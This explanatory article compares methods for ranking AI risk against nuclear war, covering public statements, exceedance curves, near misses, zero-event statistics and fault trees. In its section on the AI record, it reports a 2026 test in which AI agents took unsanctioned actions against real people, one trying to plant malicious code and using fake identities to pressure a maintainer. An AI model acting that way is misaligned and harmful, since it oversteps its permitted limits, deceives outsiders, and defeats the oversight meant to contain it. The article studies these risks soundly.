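# Methods for ranking AI risk against nuclear and other security threats

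## What it means to say that one threat is riskier than another

Comparative risk assessment means judging which of several possible harms is more likely, worse, or both. Governments use it to divide money and attention among floods, epidemics, terrorism and war, and officials and researchers now often assess artificial intelligence alongside these threats. Their comparisons draw on counts of past accidents, causal models, surveys of experts, forecasting contests and official registers of national risks. Most of these methods work best for harms that occur often. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in August 1945, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, so ranking the two largely means comparing events without precedent.

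### Public comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons

The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The statement does not rank AI above or below nuclear war, or treat the two as equal. It recommends a priority, which depends on more than risk, since a smaller danger can deserve money first if it is cheaper to reduce. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War," made a stronger claim than the statement itself.

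The director of the CIA, Ratcliffe (2026), made a looser comparison in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, a June 2026 speech mostly about how the agency buys and uses technology. Recalling conversations with the president's advisers about frontier models, the most capable AI systems, he said it would "not be misplaced" to describe their capabilities "as akin to digital nuclear weapons". Ratcliffe was comparing capabilities, and he gave no probability or death toll. Two weapons of similar power can carry very different risks, depending on who holds them and what restrains their use.

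Other public figures have ranked AI against nuclear weapons directly. Elon Musk wrote in a 2014 post that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he referred back to it in September 2026, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). That same month, Bill Gates said of AI, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing." Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reported that Gates meant terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen "worse than smallpox", a danger Gates called more imminent than AI systems escaping human control.

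The claim that soldiers themselves now fear AI more than nuclear weapons rests largely on one panel at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore, on 30 May 2026. Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026) reported that the dangers of AI "eclipsed those of nuclear weapons" in that discussion, but "eclipsed" was the reporter's word. The panellists whom Bloomberg quoted talked about speed and escalation. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket forces, warned that AI could shorten decisions until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough", and the Dutch chief of defence, General Onno Eichelsheim, called AI "a huge risk in escalation". Neither ranked it against nuclear weapons. The session, titled "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability", was not explicitly about AI, according to Mothership's *No more 'freeloading',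 China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026), so the panellists' choice to spend their time on AI is some evidence of what worries them. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* took this as a sign of what defence establishments everywhere "now consider the most pressing threat". That is too much to conclude from the airtime of one panel, especially since people also talk at length about a danger because it is new.

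### Hazard, risk and the exceedance curve

Risk analysts defined their terms long before the debate about AI, mostly because of nuclear power stations. Many still use the definitions in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source will cause harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Kaplan and Garrick express this as risk = hazard / safeguards. They count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

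An analyst describes a risk fully by answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability *p* and an amount of damage *x*. Two summaries of this list matter for ranking.

Expected harm is the average harm over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability: *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … This single number doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths from a certainty of a thousand deaths. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a decision-maker who puts extra weight on extreme losses needs more than the average.

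The second summary shows how likely different levels of damage are, which the average does not. An analyst lists the scenarios from mildest to worst, then adds up their probabilities from the bottom of the list to get the chance of at least each level of damage. The graph of these sums is the exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve and regarded as the risk itself. The most famous examples came from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American analysis of nuclear power accidents, which plotted on one graph how often air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters kill at least a given number of people. If one hazard's curve lies above another's at every level of harm, that hazard is riskier whatever the threshold, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold chosen.

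Comparing risks in this way requires probabilities for events that may never have happened. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which a person can have about a one-off event. They took it as an axiom that, of any two uncertain statements, either one is more likely than the other or both are equally likely. This axiom only ranks statements, so to assign numbers they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who is exactly as confident of an event as of drawing number 632 or lower gives it a probability of 0.632.

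The claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons is an ordering, while the claim that it is ten times as dangerous is a measured ratio and needs a unit, such as expected deaths per decade. An ordering requires much less evidence but is less useful for setting a budget, because it doesn't show whether the first threat on the list deserves slightly more money than the second or a hundred times as much.

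A probability depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in it. If an intelligence chief and an AI engineer rank the same two threats differently, it may simply be because they have different information.

### Five choices that complete a comparison

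Nobody can check, or even properly disagree with, the claim that AI is riskier than nuclear proliferation until the speaker has settled five things.

Comparing the risk of two threats requires specifying, among other things, the event whose probability is being estimated. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* notes that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement refers to extinction but doesn't explain how AI could cause it. When CBS asked, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, replied that there were "numerous pathways". A forecaster would have to specify which pathways count before estimating their probability.

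The severity threshold, the least harm that counts as the event, also matters, as Gates's remarks show. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, opened by reporting that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, but then quoted him as saying that AI could drive events that cause a billion deaths, "even though it's pretty hard to get to 100%". A billion people is roughly an eighth of the world's population. Gates was therefore describing a catastrophe that AI is already powerful enough to cause if the threshold is a tenth of humanity, but one that he thinks is hard to bring about if the threshold is extinction.

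A probability also needs a time horizon, the period it covers. Engineers usually quote the chance of an accident per year, and even a small yearly chance can become large over a century. Speakers on AI often leave out the period or mix two different ones. Gates said that the ability to help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions "exists today", but that leaves open when, or whether, anyone will use it.

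Both hazards also depend on the policies assumed, which are the safeguards in Kaplan and Garrick's fraction. Some of the analysts who spoke to ABC News thought a loss of control over AI likely if the industry fails to impose adequate safeguards. A newspaper that drops that condition changes the forecast's meaning. Nuclear risk also depends on policy. At the Singapore panel, Major General Meng Xiangqing of the Chinese army argued that the world would be safer if more countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It would be unfair to compare AI under today's rules with nuclear war under a treaty that does not exist, or the reverse. Awareness is also a safeguard, because a warning that people heed lowers the risk it describes.

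Lastly, ranking threats requires deciding whose harm counts. Ratcliffe spoke of American strategic advantage and "the national security of our people". On the panel in Singapore, Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, spoke for civilians in war zones. The 2023 signatories were concerned with all of humanity, and people disagree about whether the harm of extinction includes the lives that future generations would never have.

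Set against these five requirements, the public statements turn out to be incomplete in different places.

| Statement | Event | Severity threshold | Time horizon | Policies assumed | Whose harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction from AI, by any route | Everyone, for AI; none for nuclear war | None | None given | Humanity |
| Ratcliffe, 2026 | None; a likeness of capabilities | None | None | None given | Mainly the United States |
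| Singapore panel, in Bloomberg, 2026 | Escalation faster than people can judge | None | Present wars onward | None for AI | Civilians and states at war |
| Gates, in Osmonbekov, 2026 | Biological attack with AI help | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Capability exists now; no period for its use | Present safeguards, which he finds too weak | Humanity |

Gates's claim comes closest to something a forecaster could use, but he did not say whether the nuclear threat he had in mind was one bomb, a war between two regional powers or an exchange of whole arsenals.

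### Why proliferation and "AI risk" are unlike things

Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, is a possible cause of nuclear war but causes no deaths by itself. Nuclear war is an outcome, and it could also break out between states that have had the bomb for decades. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, proliferation adds to the hazard, and the risk then depends on everything that prevents the weapons from being used.

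Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that another state builds a nuclear bomb in the next ten years. The chance of nuclear war in that period is 6 per cent if it does and 4 per cent if it does not, which averages to an overall chance of 5 per cent. Stopping proliferation for certain would reduce that to 4 per cent, so proliferation contributes one percentage point. If an equally deadly AI catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance over the same period, AI is riskier than nuclear proliferation but less risky than nuclear war, and either comparison could be reported as "AI versus nuclear". Proliferation's contribution could even be negative, if new arsenals prevented more nuclear wars than they caused.

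"AI risk" is broader still, because it covers several hazards: misuse, in which people use AI to do harm; accidents, in which a system fails at its task; and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the will of those responsible for them. Being confident about one of these gives little reason to be confident about the others. The specialists whom ABC News interviewed all accepted that AI could do substantial harm in some form, but they disagreed sharply about loss of control. Peter Slattery of MIT said that he gave it credence, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the attention to existential risk "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Averaging their views on "AI risk" would therefore not produce an estimate for any particular hazard.

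A fair comparison matches outcomes with outcomes or causes with causes. An analyst can compare a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity with an AI-assisted epidemic that does the same, or compare one more state having a bomb with one more group having a model that can guide the design of a pathogen. Even then, the categories can overlap. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could help to trigger a nuclear war. An analyst has to attribute those deaths to either AI or nuclear weapons, or count them twice.

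### A worked example

In a hypothetical comparison of two threats, threat A is an attack with a weapon that several groups already hold. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1 million people and a further 0.1 per cent chance of one that kills 200 million. Threat B is an attack with a weapon that nobody will be able to build for five years. From the sixth year on, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 1 billion people. The comparison assumes that policies stay as they are, every death counts the same, and what happens in one year does not change the odds in the next.

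If an event has a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For threat A, *p* is 2.1 per cent when the threshold is a million deaths, because the rarer, deadlier attack also passes that threshold. When the threshold is 100 million, *p* is 0.1 per cent. For threat B, *n* excludes the first five years.

| Time horizon | Severity threshold | Threat A | Threat B | Riskier |
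|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 million deaths | 10.1% | 0% | A |
| 5 years | 100 million deaths | 0.5% | 0% | A |
| 30 years | 1 million deaths | 47.1% | 22.2% | A |
| 30 years | 100 million deaths | 3.0% | 22.2% | B |

Over 30 years, raising the threshold from 1 million deaths to 100 million puts B in first place. With the threshold held at 100 million, lengthening the horizon also puts B first. By the end of the sixth year, B is at 1.0 per cent and A at 0.6 per cent. Such a change of order is called a rank reversal. In this example it results from changing the threshold or the horizon, not from new information about either weapon or a mistake in the arithmetic.

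A and B can be correctly compared in several ways, and the ratio between them varies even more than their order. Over 30 years, A is about twice as likely as B to kill at least a million people, while B is more than seven times as likely to kill at least 100 million. Expected deaths are 6.6 million for A and 250 million for B, nearly forty times as many.

The other choices can also reverse the order. If new safeguards cut B's yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, its 30-year chance of killing 100 million falls to 1.2 per cent and A again ranks first. A government that counts only its own citizens would rank A first throughout if B's weapon could not reach them. Some rankings are less sensitive to these choices. Over five years, A ranks first at every threshold that either weapon could reach, so two officials with different ideas of a catastrophe would still agree on the order.

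### Harm that builds slowly

The example assumes that each attack happens at a definite moment and kills a definite number of people. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to this picture in *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) that also appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Responding to the 2023 statement, they argue that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear strike borrows an analogy from the early Cold War and ignores what people later learned about nuclear danger. They propose nuclear winter as a better model, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun, harvests fail, and the damage spreads through systems that nobody fully understands. Their examples of AI harm also spread gradually through society. Disinformation sows distrust, recommendation algorithms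 deepen polarization, and synthetic media erode a shared sense of what is real. They also consider the sudden-strike analogy dangerous, because all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the worst dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

If they are right, a single severity score is hard to assign to harm that unfolds over time, because the score depends on when the damage is counted. A threat that kills 400,000 people a year for 30 years kills 12 million, nearly twice the expected toll of threat A, but an analyst looking for a million deaths in any one year would miss it. Nuclear war poses the same problem, since a count made a week after the war would leave out everyone who starved later.

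Threats can also cause different kinds of harm. A single score that covers both deaths and damage to institutions, such as lost trust and weakened elections, needs an exchange rate between them. For mixed damage, Kaplan and Garrick suggested replacing the single curve with a surface that has one axis for each type of harm and whose height shows the chance of exceeding both amounts at once. This keeps the information but often doesn't produce a ranking, because one threat may cause more deaths and the other more damage to institutions.

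The objection applies well to disinformation but less well to Gates's engineered pathogen, because an epidemic can kill millions within months and deaths are a reasonable first measure of its severity. An analyst who wants a single severity score for "AI" has to combine the two hazards, and the score will depend mostly on how much weight each receives.

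## The historical record of nuclear near misses and AI incidents

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count how often the event has happened. The United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan in 1945, and no country has used one in war in the 81 years since. There have been no AI catastrophes on that scale, though the date from which to start counting is debatable. Because these counts are so small, analysts also study near misses, such as false alarms and crises.

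### False alarms and crises

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a Soviet strike on its way. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, an aide telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. The following June, a faulty 46-cent computer chip put 2s in place of zeros in routine messages. The messages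 then reported 2 and later 200 submarine-launched missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A satellite system reported five American missiles and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was covering for a sick colleague. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, according to Chatham House, a London think tank, but he reported the warning as false. Radar had not confirmed it, and he doubted that a first strike would consist of so few missiles from a single base. The satellite's sensors had picked up reflected sunlight. Historians are unsure whether the warning also went straight to the General Staff, and Soviet policy was probably to launch only once an attack was under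 way, so nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack.

Accounts differ about how close a Soviet submarine came to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American ships dropped depth charges to force the submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried the torpedo. In one version, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped to calm the captain and the submarine never came close to firing. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives both versions. It compiles 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but does not estimate how close each came to nuclear war, because experts disagree.

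### Fragility or working safeguards

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has landed on tails, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the coin teetered on its edge first, which is evidence that heads was possible. Hellman's other example is Concorde, which had no fatal accident before July 2000, even though its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. The fatal crash began in the same way. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* likewise attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck, and to individuals who often disobeyed protocol.

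Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded, by contrast, that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that no incident came very close. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, similarly told the president in 1980 to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the same alarm might have had a worse outcome during a political crisis, or if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

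Both sides can accept the same facts, because they disagree about what would have happened next. Separate sensors contradicted the 1979 alarm, which makes it fairly good evidence for Brown's view. Petrov's case is weaker evidence, because so much depended on who was on duty.

Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at 1 in 100, while Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Hellman estimates the present risk of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, partly by arguing that 0.1 per cent would be too low. At 0.1 per cent, the world could expect to go about a thousand years without a nuclear war. Hellman expects about fifteen crises like the Cuban one in that time, and thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. The chance that at least one does is 99.8 per cent using Kennedy's lower figure but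 only 14 per cent using Bundy's, so the argument against 0.1 per cent fails if Bundy's figure is right.

Near misses can also mislead people who live through them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen then underestimate the danger and take more risks, according to their abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. The record is also incomplete because some files are classified, as the political scientist Bennett points out, so the true number of close calls is presumably higher.

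### The statistics of an event that has not happened

Dividing the number of nuclear wars since 1945 by the number of years gives a yearly chance of zero, which is no use as a forecast. Surgeons who have never had a particular complication face the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the "rule of three": after *n* trials without the event, where *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3/*n*. For 81 years without nuclear war, that limit is 3.7 per cent a year. If the true chance were higher, a run that long would have been less than about 5 per cent likely. The true chance could also be far lower.

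A Bayesian estimate requires a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible yearly chances before seeing the data. A convenient choice is a prior with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* years. After 81 years without an event, the estimated chance for the next year is *a* / (*a* + *b* + 81).

Laplace's rule of succession treats every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the estimate is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, sets both to one half. This puts extra weight on chances near 0 and near 100 per cent, but the quiet years rule out the upper end, so the estimate falls to 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent.

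The formula used earlier for threats A and B treats the yearly chance as known and constant. It does not apply here, because a Bayesian estimate falls slightly after each year without the event. For the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, Laplace's rule gives 47 per cent, but the earlier formula would give 59. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same objection to commentators who turn a 1 per cent chance for next year into better-than-even odds over a century.

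| Method or prior | Chance next year | Chance of nuclear use in war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 1.2% | 47% |
| Jeffreys prior (*a* = ½, *b* = ½) | 0.6% | 28% |
| Pessimist, who began at 1 in 10 a year (*a* = 1, *b* = 9) | 1.1% | 45% |
| Optimist, who began at 1 in 1,000 a year (*a* = 1, *b* = 999) | 0.09% | 6% |
| Rule of three, upper limit held constant | 3.7% | 94% |

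The four Bayesian estimates range from 6 to 47 per cent, although all use the same 81 years of data. Those quiet years lower the pessimist's yearly estimate from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent, but the optimist's only from 0.1 per cent to 0.09 per cent. The record is long enough to be evidence against a high yearly chance, but far too short to distinguish a low chance from a very low one.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that the two standard priors are not neutral when no events have occurred, because they lead to different answers. Both also assign half their probability to chances above 50 per cent. Applied to the annual chance of nuclear war, that would mean treating war in most years as a serious possibility. They recommend a prior based on what people already know. That works for a new drug that resembles an old one,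 but no earlier class of weapon has a record that could serve the same purpose for nuclear weapons.

They also show how a cautious figure can backfire. After about 13,000 newborns had tested negative for certain metabolic disorders, Smith's daughter tested positive. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent if they used the rule-of-three ceiling as the false positive rate, but 5.3 per cent if they used their best estimate of that rate. A ranking that compared the ceiling for nuclear war with a best estimate for AI would have a similar flaw, since the choice of statistic could decide the order.

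Another weakness of Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how long each trial lasts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is one in three, but if each year is a trial, it is 10/21, or nearly half. Their corrected formula gives the same answer in any unit of time. After *T* years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is *t* / (*T* + *t*), which for nuclear use by 2100 is 48 per cent. The start date matters less in this case. Hellman's start date of 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, raises the Laplace estimate from 47 to only 51 per cent.

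These figures all cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, however small, so they cannot be compared directly with the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

### A base rate that moves

The calculations also assume that the danger stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful even for nuclear weapons. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) counts seven serious incidents during the Cold War and one since. Alfano multiplies the rate of incidents by an assumed chance of escalation to get a yearly risk of roughly 0.1 to 2 per cent for forces on high alert. Alfano acknowledges that, with only eight incidents, the result depends far more on the assumptions than on the history.

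A long record without nuclear war is weaker evidence of low risk if the conditions that produced it have gone, and conditions are changing again. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes three major powers modernising their forces while they bring AI into command systems. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) advises analysts to build such changes into their estimates.

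### What the AI record contains

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database list wrongful arrests, frauds and fatal crashes, but no catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. The entries include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and were linked to an automated flight-control system. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Managers could have reviewed operators' behaviour but rarely did, and American investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

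AI incident databases count reports of harm but not how often people used the systems safely, so they don't yield a rate. More entries may mean more danger, more use or more press attention. Most of the recorded harms, such as wrongful arrests, are also not early steps towards a catastrophe like an engineered epidemic in the way that a false missile warning is an early step towards nuclear war.

A test in July 2026 came closer to a near miss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software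 project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The incident shows that a current model can deceive and attack outsiders while pursuing a task, even when no one has told it to. It doesn't establish how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent trials, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

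It is also unclear whether the model thought its targets were fictional. AISI's early findings were mixed, and it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The argument over nuclear near misses applies here too. A person stopped the attack, as Brown would have expected, but AISI judged the margin of safety narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

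### Why the same sum fails for AI

Laplace's rule needs a start date, and its estimates for AI depend heavily on which date is chosen. Take the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people. Counting from 1956, when the field got its name, there have been 70 years without one, and the rule gives a 1.4 per cent chance for next year and 51 per cent by 2100. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, there have been four, and the figures are 17 and 94 per cent. Someone who thinks that only the next generation of models will be dangerous has no years to count yet, and the rule gives a 50 per cent chance for the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Its example is a London skyscraper that has stood for 19 years, for which the rule gives an implausible 1-in-21 chance of collapse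 in the next year.

A better start date would not solve the problem, because models and safeguards change too quickly for one year's incident rate to be a good guide to the next. Developers release more capable models every few months, and new behaviour can come with them. According to AISI, the kind of deception seen in the July test had been largely theoretical until recently. A year with few incidents among weaker models is therefore little evidence about a year with stronger ones. AISI, for example, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The rate can also fall if safeguards improve. After the incident, AISI began to add tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests.

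### What survivors cannot have seen

The historical record has a further defect as evidence about the risk of extinction from any hazard. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, and another 1,000 faced a 0.01 per cent chance, about 443 of the first group and 992 of the second would still have inhabitants after 81 years. Historians in every surviving world would find a record with no extinctions. They couldn't tell from that record alone which group their world belonged to, and philosophers dispute whether they could treat their own survival as evidence that it was one of the safer ones.

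The problem is much smaller for nuclear use in general, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. The 81 years without a nuclear attack are therefore evidence about the chance of a nuclear weapon being used, though not about the chance of a war that kills everyone. Alfano adds that the list of near misses may be biased in the same way, since the worst incidents would have left nobody to record them.

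## Causal models of nuclear war and of AI catastrophe

In a causal model, the analyst breaks a catastrophe into steps, estimates each step from whatever evidence exists, and combines the results into an overall probability. This makes it possible to use evidence about individual steps even when the full sequence has never occurred. For example, no leader has launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, but false alarms are common enough to count. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the method, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Analysts have since applied it to nuclear war and, more recently, to AI.

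### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the disaster, which analysts call the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and if their probabilities are small, the analyst can add them.

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event through branches where a safeguard works or fails. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts when a company releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether it reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

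Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. In symbols, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the bar means "given".

Suppose a country has a 50 per cent chance of a serious false alarm each year (the figures here are invented). War follows if officers judge the alarm to be real and the leader orders a launch. One year in ten is a crisis year, when everyone is more likely to believe an attack is under way.

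| Step | Calm year | Crisis year | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm occurs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Officers judge it real | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| The leader orders a launch | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| All three | 0.05% | 6% | 0.65% |

The yearly chance of war is 0.65 per cent. Multiplying the three averages would give 0.22 per cent, about a third of the true figure, because it uses the leader's average chance of ordering a launch across all years, 2.9 per cent. Of the alarms that officers judge to be real, 40 per cent come in crisis years, so a leader who receives one orders a launch 8.6 per cent of the time. Using 8.6 per cent gives the right answer. If an unauthorised launch is a separate route to war with a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent, combining the two routes with an OR gate brings the total to about 0.85 per cent.

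### A model of inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and accidental or unauthorised launches.

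The tree follows NORAD's procedure, and the model assumes that Russia's is similar. A warning from one type of sensor leads to a conference at which operators investigate it. If a second type seems to confirm the warning, NORAD calls a more serious conference. If confidence is high, the president joins a third conference and decides whether to launch. During a crisis, a single warning that operators cannot explain in time may be enough to reach the president.

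Operators usually find the fault behind a false warning if they have enough time. In the model, the chance that a warning is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time it takes to explain one. If the average were two minutes, 37 per cent of false warnings would remain unexplained after two minutes and fewer than 1 per cent after ten. A missile from a distant silo might leave leaders up to half an hour to decide, while one from a submarine close to the coast could leave them almost no time.

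In the model, false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate. For each route to war, the analyst multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance that every later safeguard fails, then adds the results to get a yearly rate of war, *x*. The chance of war within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
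| Warnings that a second type seems to confirm | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance of a nuclear attack somewhere, mostly by terrorists | Most often 5% in ten years | A survey of security experts |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm | Anywhere from 0 to 100%, with low values likelier | No launch in the very few known cases |

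The last input starts from the same assumption as Laplace's rule, so the average estimate after *n* cases without a launch is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, which occurred when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. That single case gives an average of one in three, which depends more on the starting assumption than on the 1995 incident.

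A computer ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a new value for each input each time. The yearly chance of war had a mean of 2 per cent and a median of 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. In a second version, which assumes that leaders never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the range became proportionally wider, at 0.001 to 5 per cent. Crises therefore account for about half the average risk in the main version, even though the inputs imply only about half a day of crisis in an average year.

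The historical record does little to narrow the model's estimate. The modelled warning systems had operated for 37 years without an inadvertent war, which rules out only a yearly chance above about 8 per cent. The model's median is close to Hellman's 1 per cent, but Hellman's figure covers every route to a US–Russian war and the model covers one, so the two estimates agree less than they seem to.

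The model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. An error in the assumed number of crises would affect the figures both with and without a policy, so it would partly cancel out when they are compared, but it wouldn't cancel out in a comparison with AI risk.

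### What the National Academies concluded

Hellman had called for scientific bodies to estimate how often deterrence would fail. That proposal eventually led Congress to order a study, according to a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory account by a member of the study committee. The US National Academies published two reports but did not estimate the risk in either.

The 2023 report lists seven routes to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (in which a third party sets off the war), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. Barrett and colleagues mainly modelled the misinformed route. The committee warned that its categories overlap and do not cover everything. It called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", given the large uncertainties and decision-makers' differing attitudes to risk. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as which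 nuclear facilities to inspect and how often.

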